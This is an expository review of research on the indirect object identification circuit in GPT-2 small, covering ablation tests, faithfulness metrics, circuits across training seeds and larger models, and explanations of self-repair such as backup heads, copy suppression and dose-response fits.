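Chen and colleagues consider the completeness score unreliable when researchers sample too few sets. They prefer to remove the whole circuit and test whether the model can still do the task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues found in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) that removing the IOI circuit left some of the relevant information in the rest of the model.

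### Prompts that mislead the model

The team also tried to predict the model's mistakes from the circuit. If the model finds the right name by discarding repeated ones, repeating the right name as well should cause mistakes. They repeated it by inserting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away.

The model now gave "John" the higher logit 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. An extra sentence might have caused errors regardless of its content, so in a control the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. In that case "John" had the higher logit only 0.4% of the time, and the logit difference rose slightly to 3.64.

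The circuit led to a correct prediction, but the team admitted that the prompts were simple enough to find without it, given enough effort. One of them had found the prompts after about an hour's thought. The three-step rule also doesn't explain the full result. It would discard both names and leave nothing to output, yet the model still ranked "Mary" above "John" in more than three quarters of the cases. The team saw that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but they couldn't explain what effect this had.

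### What the circuit left unexplained

All 26 components are attention heads, although half of GPT-2 small's layers are MLPs. Ablating the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other single MLP does little, but ablating all the later ones together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLPs therefore matter as a group, but the circuit doesn't show what they do. It also leaves out the effect of the layer norms.

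The team also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", though they found heads that influenced this attention, including the less distinct induction heads 5.8 and 5.9. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) partly explain it for head 8.6. They split each of GPT-2 small's 72 weight matrices into 6,144 simple components and traced which components feed which. Information from duplicate token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 reaches a component of 8.6's key matrix. Removing this component and a matching one from the query matrix greatly weakened the head's attention to the second "John". Several similar components remain only partly understood. The researchers had to decompose all the model's weight matrices for this result, but they can use the same decomposition to study other behaviors, as they did for words about news organizations.

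The results also vary a lot from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation of the logit difference was about 40% of its mean, and the Redwood team had no good hypothesis for why, though they suspected that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates and that meaning also has some influence. For example, "a dog" is a plausible continuation when someone decides to give a bone, but less so when they decide to give a kiss. Almost all the team's measurements were averages over the whole set of prompts, which can't reveal such differences. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn more generally that an explanation with a small average error may still fail badly on some inputs, perhaps because the model uses another mechanism there.

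In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, the team again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output. Some of these heads did not attend to either name, so the name-mover account did not fully apply to the larger model.

### Looking under the streetlight

The Redwood researchers called their approach "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. They chose IOI largely because it follows a crisp rule, and they thought it was probably unrepresentative of how hard interpretability is in general. They suspected that most of what language models do comes from masses of correlations spread over many components.

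Shortly before the paper appeared, Redwood Research asked the public to suggest more behaviors to study, and its criteria show how strong this selection was. A good task had to occur in the training text and follow a simple heuristic, ideally one a short program could carry out. GPT-2 small also had to follow that heuristic already. Besides IOI, the list included forming acronyms, guessing email addresses and choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

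Such criteria can mislead anyone who later tries to estimate returns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-2 small has 1,000 behaviors, of which 50 follow a simple rule and take 100 days each to explain, while the others take 1,000 days each. If researchers begin with those 50, they will see constant returns for 5,000 days and then a tenfold fall. Someone who extrapolated from the early papers would expect to explain the whole model in 100,000 days, but it would take 955,000. If researchers never move beyond those 50, we can infer little about the other 950 from their steady progress.

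IOI became an easy choice for later researchers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses it because the answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and earlier results are available for comparison. These are sensible reasons, but they concentrate work on one behavior. If new papers on IOI began to add less, that might mean only that little was left to learn about this behavior, while most of GPT-2 small remained unstudied.

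## Later tests of that circuit on other prompts, training runs and models

Most of what researchers have learned about the IOI circuit since 2022 is how much of the model's behavior it leaves out and how much of it is specific to one trained model. Alexandre Variengien, one of the five people who found the circuit, saw an early sign of these limits when testing it more strictly than the original paper had.

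The test, causal scrubbing, also came from Redwood Research. It uses an explanation to predict which changes inside the model should make no difference. For example, if a head matters only because it records which name has occurred twice, we should be able to replace its output with its output on any other prompt that repeats the same name. *Causal scrubbing* describes starting at the model's output and working backwards, randomizing whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

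Variengien used a simple version with two prompts at a time. Paths in the circuit received the original prompt, and all other paths received a prompt with the same template but random names for the subject and the indirect object. In the first experiment, MLPs could pass information along any path, because the 2022 paper made no claims about them. The logit difference fell to 50% of its original value. In the second, stricter experiment, the heads in the circuit could influence each other only directly, and the logit difference fell to 22%. The 2022 paper had reported 87% for the same 26 heads.

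These are averages over 100 prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. The standard error of each average is about 6 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between these averages and 87%. But results varied widely from prompt to prompt. If the values roughly followed a normal distribution, the scrubbed model gave "John" the higher score on about a fifth of the prompts in the first experiment and more than a third in the second. The intact model does so on less than 1%.

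Variengien gave two reasons for the gap. The paper had replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, while scrubbing replaces them with outputs from another prompt, which does more damage on this task. Scrubbing also tests paths instead of whole heads. In the paper's test, the name movers could still read the induction heads' output at the second "John" directly, although the circuit has no such connection. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than it had seemed from the 87%, but still guessed that the circuit was one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task. Many other paths matter, and nobody had a short description of them.

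### How the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that anyone who tests a circuit has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to change a component's output everywhere, along one connection or along a whole path
- what to put in its place
- at which tokens to do this
- whether to damage a run on the intact prompt or repair a run on an altered one
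- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same six choices. The Redwood team had described a circuit made of specific connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, the mismatch Variengien had noticed.

Even small details of the test change the score. In a post summarizing *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, the researchers report that prompts in which the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave") score systematically higher than those in which it comes second. The score also rises when the averages that replace heads' outputs are taken over more prompts. Averaging over only about four prompts reproduces the published 87%. The researchers suspect that an average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards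 particular wrong answers, while an average over more prompts only removes information. The 87% therefore probably understates how well the circuit does on the original kind of test, though causal scrubbing suggests that this kind of test was too easy.

In 2024 Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed optimal ablation, which replaces each ablated component's output with a trained constant instead of an average. Training chooses the constants that keep the remaining model's predictions as close as possible to the full model's. Their reasoning is that an arbitrary constant can disrupt later components because they never normally receive it, and this disruption is not evidence of whether the ablated component carried useful information.

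*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tried all three replacements on the 26 heads. On a scale from 0 (everything ablated) to 1 (the full model), the circuit scored 0.956 with averages, 0.906 with trained constants and 0.644 with outputs from another prompt. Trained constants presumably score lower than averages because they are trained to match the model's whole output distribution rather than the logit difference.

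Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. This makes it hard to measure progress from published scores. If one paper reports 87% for a circuit and a later one reports 95%, the later circuit may be better, or the later test may be easier. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that the circuit found also depends on the search settings. Varying several of them at once produced many different IOI circuits from GPT-2 small, and no method consistently gave more similar circuits than the others.

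### Altered prompts

The three-step rule discards every repeated name, so a circuit that follows it should fail when both names repeat. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on such prompts and found that it still worked. The model reused all the circuit's heads on altered prompts and only added connections into them.

The Redwood team's definition of the circuit may explain part of this. The circuit includes the heads that detect repetition only at the second "John". If "Mary" also occurs twice, the test replaces those heads' outputs at the second "Mary" with averages, which removes the signal that "Mary" has repeated. The circuit may then do well partly because that signal is no longer there to interfere.

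Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, instead searched for a new circuit on each kind of prompt. They wrote seven variants of IOI that differed in complexity (two people or three), syntax (e.g. active or passive) or vocabulary (names or single letters). For each variant, an automated search used 600 prompts to select the 5% of connections that seemed to matter most. They then tested each circuit on related variants, and counted a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the sampling noise.

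In GPT-2 small they compared seven pairs of variants. In six pairs, only one variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts, and in the seventh, neither did. The six pairs fit what Nainani and colleagues found, because a circuit for a harder variant could contain the circuit for an easier one plus some extra connections, though they would also fit two different mechanisms that partly overlap. The seventh pair is better evidence for different mechanisms, but it is a single pair, and its circuits came from the kind of search whose results depend on the settings.

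Rai, Geva and Yao also showed that a circuit with a high faithfulness score can combine more than one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, they searched for a single circuit using an equal mixture of sums and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found using sums alone also scored 0.92 on sums, but −0.17 on boxes, so the first circuit was a blend of two mechanisms, although it had looked like one good circuit. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The Redwood team had suspected that GPT-2 small uses slightly different circuits for the team's 15 templates, and their faithfulness score could not have ruled this out.

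### The model's mistakes

If a circuit explains how a model chooses between two names, it should also choose the wrong name when the model does. Zhang and colleagues checked this for the 26-head circuit. GPT-2 small scored the wrong name higher on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The researchers measured how often the circuit picked the same name as the model.

| Replacement for the other heads' outputs | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
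| --- | --- | --- |
| Averages | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Outputs from a prompt with three different names | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Trained constants | about 100% | 10.0% |

A program that always gave the correct name would score 100% and 0%, and the circuit comes close to that in the first and third rows. It is therefore a better description of a good way to do the task than of GPT-2 small. In the second row it reproduced 40.6% of the model's mistakes, but it also went wrong on many prompts that the model gets right. Automatically found circuits had the same weakness. With averages, the best of them reproduced 41.7% of the mistakes, although the search had aimed to match the model's full output, not the correct answer.

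Most mistakes may be near ties, in which any small disturbance can change the model's answer. To test whether this explained the difference, Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes with correct answers that the model had chosen by equally small margins. This removed much of the difference in some other tasks, but for IOI a gap remained in every configuration they reported.

They next searched for the missing parts among 3,574 candidates, each a head at one kind of position, and selected 63. Adding these to the original circuit's 26 parts made it more than three times as large. On 26,000 fresh prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes, compared with 14.2% for the original. Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41%, and biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20%. The extended circuit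 matched the model on 137 more mistakes than the original did, but no longer matched it on 106 prompts that the model gets right. Because mistakes are so rare, overall agreement hardly changed, and a test that averages over all prompts would have missed the improvement.

Many of the 137 mistakes depend on the object being given. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with the corresponding information from a prompt with "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 cases. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object seems to influence the S-inhibition heads, which then fail to steer the name movers away from "John". A separate effect starts in the first layer, where five heads change the representation of the correct name that later heads use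 to locate it. Restoring this effect alone reproduced 35 of the mistakes.

This adds to the 2022 account, in which the Redwood team could only guess that meaning plays a role. It also answers the objection that rare mistakes are just noise, since most of them have a cause that one can remove. However, Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object matters. A circuit could also reproduce every mistake and still compute its answers differently from the model.

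### Three heads and 26

In November 2026, He, Wu and colleagues reported a much smaller number for the same task in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They paired each prompt with one that differs only in the repeated name, so that John gives the drink in the first and Mary gives it in the second. They ran the first prompt but replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token with those from the second prompt. The replacement succeeds if the model then ranks "John", the second prompt's answer, above "Mary".

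Let $\mu_S$ be the share of prompt pairs on which this works for a set of heads $S$. The quantity of interest is the size of the smallest set that succeeds more often than a threshold $\tau$:

$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}$$

The team selected the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tried all $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ subsets of them on each of 2,048 prompt pairs. They also tried all 144 heads individually and all 10,296 pairs of them. With a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 small needs exactly three heads. These are 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, three of the four S-inhibition heads that the Redwood team had identified.

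They did the same for five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, which researchers at Stanford had trained using the same recipe but different random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

| Model | Best single head | Best two heads | Best three heads | Smallest set above 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
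| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

Finding three heads doesn't contradict finding 26, because the two experiments measured different things. He and colleagues tested how many heads one has to change to change the answer while the rest of the model keeps working. The Redwood team tested how many heads the model needs to produce the answer when averages replace all the others. The three heads pass on which name repeats, but they depend on the duplicate token and induction heads to detect the repetition first, and the name movers still have to copy a name afterwards. Nine of the 26 heads act at earlier tokens, so an experiment at the last token could not have selected them.

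For GPT-2 small, the result mostly confirms what the Redwood team had found when they reversed the signals from all four S-inhibition heads. It also proves that, on these prompts, no single head or pair of heads would be enough.

The number three also depends on the threshold, since the best three-head set only just exceeds 90%. At 95%, GPT-2 small needs four of the 14 heads, and two of the five seed models need three. Stanford also trained the seed models on different text and scaled attention slightly differently, so the extra head in GPT-2 small may not be due to chance.

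### What 100 prompts can establish

Researchers usually report a circuit's success rate as estimated on a batch of prompts. Suppose they try every set of up to three of the 14 heads on the same 100 prompts, and announce that three heads are enough if any set succeeds more than 90 times. When the threshold was half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, He and colleagues found that researchers following this procedure would falsely announce that three heads were enough 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

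Sampling error explains this. At a true rate near 90%, the standard error on 100 prompts is 3 percentage points, six times the gap to be detected. Trying hundreds of sets makes the problem worse, because one of them may score well by chance. The 38% applies only to claims this close to the threshold, so it is not an error rate for published circuits.

Their alternative is a test that keeps drawing prompts until the evidence is strong enough, and that wrongly asserts a claim at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. If the best set succeeds at rate $\mu$, any such test that always gets there in the end needs on average at least

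$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\tau)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(\mu,\tau) \approx \frac{(\mu-\tau)^2}{2\tau(1-\tau)}$$

interventions, where kl measures how easily one can tell the two success rates apart. Halving the gap therefore makes the claim four times as expensive. For GPT-2 small, with a rate of 90.53%, a threshold of 90% and $\alpha = 0.05$, the minimum is about 19,000 interventions, and the test typically took 94,000. For the seed 21 model, whose best pair succeeds 96.3% of the time, it took 528.

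Running 94,000 interventions takes little compute on a model this small, and researchers can estimate from a pilot study how many a claim will need. In seven other models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues registered such predictions in advance, and 89% of the certified claims needed a number within the predicted range.

### Other training runs

Head labels don't carry over from one training run to another, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. It therefore means nothing that seed 343's pair, 8.6 and 10.0, has the same labels as an S-inhibition head and a name mover in GPT-2 small. Depth is more consistent, since in each of the five seed models one head of the pair is in layer 8 and the other is in layer 9 or 10. But the experiment shows only that these heads carry the answer, which they could do either by steering the model away from a name or by copying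 one.

The number of heads needed to carry the answer can vary too. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, that differed only in their seeds. All ten finished with at least 90% accuracy on IOI. One head was enough in two runs, two heads were enough in four runs, and three heads were enough in three runs. In the remaining run, no pair was enough, and the smallest set the search found had five heads. Across the ten runs, the success rate of the best single head ranged from 23.6% to 99.4%.

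Even within one run, the arrangement kept changing. In the run they followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end at step 143,000, while the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29% and the smallest set they found changed size twelve times. If OpenAI had stopped training GPT-2 small earlier or later, the Redwood team might well have drawn a different diagram for a model that behaved the same.

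*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) had already described this turnover in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over the course of training. Different heads performed the same role at different times, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and models of different sizes had similar algorithms and types of head. This suggests that categories such as "name mover" and "S-inhibition head" are more likely to remain valid than the labels given to the circuit's 26 individual heads.

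### Larger models

Early evidence from larger models was less encouraging. *Interpretability in the Wild* reported heads in GPT-2 medium that directly affected the output but attended to neither name. He and colleagues later found small sets of heads that carry the answer in all seven of the larger models they tested. In the largest, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion parameters and 784 heads, two to seven heads are enough to meet the 90% threshold. In each of the other six models, six or fewer are enough. They had to search each model separately, since knowing the circuit in GPT-2 small doesn't help locate the heads in Qwen, but the search was automatic.

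Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, stopped looking for heads altogether. Schiffman argues that training selects for behavior and leaves the wiring open, so researchers should look for what different models have in common. The method searches the running sum for a few directions that both vary between prompts and affect the answer. Let each row of a matrix $H$ be the model's activation on one prompt, minus the average, and let $J$ contain the derivatives of the output with respect to those activations. The method factorizes their product,

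$$H J^\top = U \Sigma V^\top$$

and uses the first $r$ columns of $U$, mapped back into activation space as $H^\top U_r$, to define a subspace that Schiffman calls an algorithmic core. A core is sufficient if the model still does the task when one keeps only that subspace, and necessary if the model fails when one removes it.

Schiffman applied this to IOI in three sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, the largest with 32 billion parameters. A core at the last token alone was sufficient for the behavior but not necessary. Removing it left the behavior largely intact, perhaps partly because later components can compensate for what an experimenter removes (self-repair). Schiffman therefore used two cores, one at the repeated name and one at the last token. The S-inhibition heads connect these two positions in GPT-2 small.

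Together, the two cores had between 16 and 143 dimensions, depending on the model, which was less than 5% of those available. Schiffman measured performance by AUC, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the model consistently gives the wrong name. On new sentences with new names, keeping only the two cores gave an AUC above 0.99. Removing both gave between 0.53 and 0.69, so in some models a little of the ability survived. Reversing the signal in either core alone made the model choose the wrong name, with an AUC below 0.07.

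Schiffman then fitted a matrix $A$ that predicts the state of the core at the last token, $z_E$, from the state of the core at the repeated name, $z_S$:

$$\hat{z}_E = \bar{z}_E + A\,(z_S - \bar{z}_S)$$

When Schiffman replaced the state at the repeated name with the one from the opposite prompt, the matrix predicted on average 77% of the resulting change at the last token, even though it was fitted without any such replacements. A matrix from one model, translated into another model's coordinates, still predicted 60% on average, but it predicted none of the change when the translation was scrambled.

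This is the best evidence so far that part of what researchers learned about IOI in GPT-2 small also holds for much larger models of other families. In all six, a low-dimensional signal identifying the repeated name forms at that name's second occurrence, and a roughly linear step carries it to the end of the sentence. But the shared part is much less detailed than the original circuit. We can't tell from the matrix which heads carry the signal or how the model detected the repetition. To find the cores, Schiffman also needed pairs of prompts that differ only in which name repeats. That required knowing beforehand to look for repetition, and for IOI that knowledge came from the 2022 study of GPT-2 small.

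## Why other heads take over when one is removed

When the Redwood team removed all three name mover heads, backup heads took over and the logit difference on IOI fell by only 5%. This self-repair is a problem for the whole field because ablation is the standard way to find out what a component does, and a component that others replace will look unimportant.

According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, the eight backup heads were already active before the name movers were removed. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two mostly copied "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later measured how much the backups took over. In its version of the experiment, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When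 the name movers were removed but the backups were held at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups therefore do some of the repair, but this doesn't explain why a model would have them.

### The dropout guess

The Redwood team guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that sets a random share of activations to zero at each step. A model trained this way does better if it can still predict well with parts missing, and spare name movers would help with that.

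Early evidence against the guess about dropout came from GPT-Neo, a model of about the same size that was reportedly trained without it. Soon after the IOI paper appeared, a researcher gave GPT-Neo ten random tokens followed by the same ten. Four heads in layer 6 attended as induction heads do. Removing one of them, 6.1, made the model's predictions worse. Removing the other three improved the predictions when 6.1 was intact but worsened them when it had already been removed. The researcher tentatively concluded that models trained without dropout still compensate for removed heads, though less than models trained with it.

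McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed one attention layer at a time on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete played. When they removed a layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the resulting drop in the score of the model's preferred answer.

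This shows that self-repair can arise without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say it also disproves the Redwood team's guess, but dropout may still have given GPT-2 small more self-repair than it would otherwise have. Testing this would require training two copies that differ only in dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would reward a model for having spares.

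### A head that suppresses predictions

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained part of the effect without appealing to backup heads. They studied head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, and found that on ordinary text it lowers the score of almost any earlier word that the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

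A head that cancels part of what another head adds makes the model appear to repair itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a name mover raises "Mary" above "John" by 2.0 and head 10.7 cancels 70% of whatever the name mover adds.

| | Name mover | Head 10.7 | Everything else | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact model | 2.0 | −1.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Name mover removed | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

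The name mover contributes 2.0, so removing it should lower the total from 1.6 to −0.4. The total falls only to 1.0, because head 10.7 has nothing left to suppress. An experimenter would record 1.4 of self-repair, although no component has taken over the name mover's work.

In the real model, McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and added up the resulting changes in later components' contributions. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. Most of the backup heads instead attend to "Mary" less when a name mover copies it, so when the name mover is removed, they attend to "Mary" more and copy it themselves. The researchers could not identify the signal that controls this. Removing only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary" had little effect on most of the backups, so something else in that output must reduce their attention to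 "Mary".

Their explanation of head 10.7 itself was unusually complete. They first read the mechanism off the weights. If the head attends to a token, it lowers that token's own score, and for 84.7% of the vocabulary the token is among the ten whose scores fall most. They then reduced the head to this mechanism. It could attend only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower the score of a token it attended to. The share of the head's effect that survives is

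$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

where each $D$ is the average distance (KL divergence) between the intact model's predictions and those of the altered model. $D_{\text{reduced}}$ is for the model with the reduced head, and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ for the model in which an average replaces the head's direct effect on the output. A reduced head that changed nothing would score 100%. The result was 76.9%, measured on a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text.

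This result covers one head, where the IOI circuit covers 26, but it holds across ordinary text. It also connects earlier findings, because 10.7 does more than any other head in GPT-2 small to lower the scores of tokens that an induction head would raise. A head that had seemed specific to IOI therefore has a general function. McDougall and colleagues could not say when the head suppresses a copied word or how strongly, and they had only theories about why such heads form. Removing 10.7's direct effect does change the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the Redwood team's speculation that negative heads limit the loss from confident mistakes.

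### Several causes at once

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several families of models, including GPT-2, using ordinary text instead of IOI. They defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct contribution to it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

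They found it in many late heads, even in heads with no attention or MLP layer after them that could compensate. Part of the explanation is layer normalization, which divides the final running sum by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the sum shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

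Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The second term is −0.51, but the first is +0.30, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss of the head's contribution, and it also raises the scores of other tokens.

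Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers. They consider the estimate rough because they had to cap each token's percentage at 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average. Rescaling can't be the main reason the backup heads in IOI take over, because those heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effect when Gong and colleagues held the normalization fixed.

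A second cause, similar to copy suppression, is that a few MLP neurons partly cancel what an earlier head has written, and they cancel less when that head is removed. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160m, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens where repair was strongest and listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each. No neuron was among the ten on more than 16% of those tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, so this explanation leaves out much of what happens in the layer.

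The amount of repair for the same head also varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

One speculative explanation is that each layer treats the current running sum as a rough guess and reduces the remaining error. If so, several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one usually does it first. Consistent with this, the backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names in some ordinary text, and they begin to copy names on IOI when they receive the running sum that the name movers normally read. However, induction heads and previous-token heads did not seem to have such replacements, so the explanation probably fits only some of the model's work.

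### Ablations as doses

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation. Their main experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). The models had to judge whether a statement was true, and each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers call these neurons the core.

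Instead of removing the core, they set it to a series of values. Let $a$ be a core neuron's value on one statement and $a'$ its value on the partner. The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$\frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

The neuron has its normal value at $\lambda = 1$ and its partner's value at $\lambda = -1$. At $\lambda = 0$, its value is halfway between the two and favors neither verdict.

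An ordinary ablation may push a signal in one direction instead of simply removing information. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2 on this scale, which is a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which exaggerates the "false" signal that was already there.

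At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributes to the right verdict. They replaced its value with the one it has on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the score for the right verdict fell relative to the wrong one. They found that this contribution roughly follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

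"Own" is what the component contributes when the core favors neither verdict, and $\gamma$ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A component with negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, and one with positive $\gamma$ is a relay.

One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma has $\gamma = -0.727$ and, on true statements, an own contribution of −0.332. The fitted line gives these values:

| Dose $\lambda$ | Contribution to the right verdict |
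| --- | --- |
| 1 (intact) | −1.06 |
| 0.5 | −0.70 |
| 0 | −0.33 |
| −0.5 | +0.03 |
| −1 | +0.40 |

This neuron works against the right verdict by about 1.06 in the intact model, but by only 0.33 when the core's signal disappears. The same coefficient applies at every dose, including in the intact model, so nothing needs to switch on to produce this improvement of 0.73. Someone who compared only these two states might conclude that the neuron had responded to the damage. Head 10.7 in the invented example behaves the same way, with a coefficient of −1.4.

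The core could affect 81 later components across the four models. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation checked. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because removing an output usually shortens the running sum, while swapping one natural value for another doesn't have to.

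They then tested the account on IOI in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core. They examined the ten heads in layers 10 and 11 that earlier studies had assigned a role in the task. Seven followed the line, all of them counterweights, and head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. Two of the other three hardly responded. The third, the negative head 11.10, followed a curve, apparently because it receives the name movers' signal largely through 10.7. When the researchers set 10.7 to the same dose as the core, the curve became nearly straight.

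The result for GPT-2 small is less secure than "seven of ten" suggests. When Ahmad and colleagues left the intact model out of the fit, two of the heads no longer passed, and a head in an earlier layer, which the name movers cannot affect, began to pass. With the comparison set up differently, all ten passed. The evidence for a straight line in particular is also limited. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would do fairly well, and in the larger models a quadratic curve predicted them better. The line fails beyond a dose of −1. The 52 counterweights came from a set of components chosen because their weights favor or suppress words like "true" and "wrong", so the proportion may differ among other components.

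### Backups and counterweights

The dose account is weakest for the backup heads, whose behavior first raised the puzzle. The steepest slope among them is −0.127, and the slopes of all nine heads other than 10.7 add up to less than half of 10.7's. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11 when all three name movers were removed. These numbers don't conflict, because the two studies removed different heads and measured different things, but it is still unclear how much of the backups' behavior the line explains.

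A negative slope also doesn't distinguish a component that opposes the answer from a backup that supplies it when other components are removed. A head whose own contribution is 0.5 and whose slope is −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 at a dose of zero, as a dormant backup would. Gong and colleagues describe backups this way and prove that measurements of single components in an intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their method therefore ranks heads by how much more removing each one matters after the name movers are gone. It scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

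Ahmad and colleagues may be right that one formula describes many cases of self-repair, while McDougall and colleagues are right that negative heads and backup heads have different mechanisms. The formula gives the size of a component's response, but researchers still have to find out how each component produces it. With the formula, they no longer need to assume that something in the model detects the damage.

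### A late explanation, tested on an old model

From 2022 to 2024, most studies of self-repair made it look more complicated. The dose account made it look simpler, four years after the Redwood team reported the puzzle. This is evidence against the idea that there was nothing left to learn about a heavily studied circuit. The experiment on GPT-2 small needed only 300 pairs of prompts and a way to set two heads to intermediate values. Researchers could have run it in 2022 if they had thought of it.

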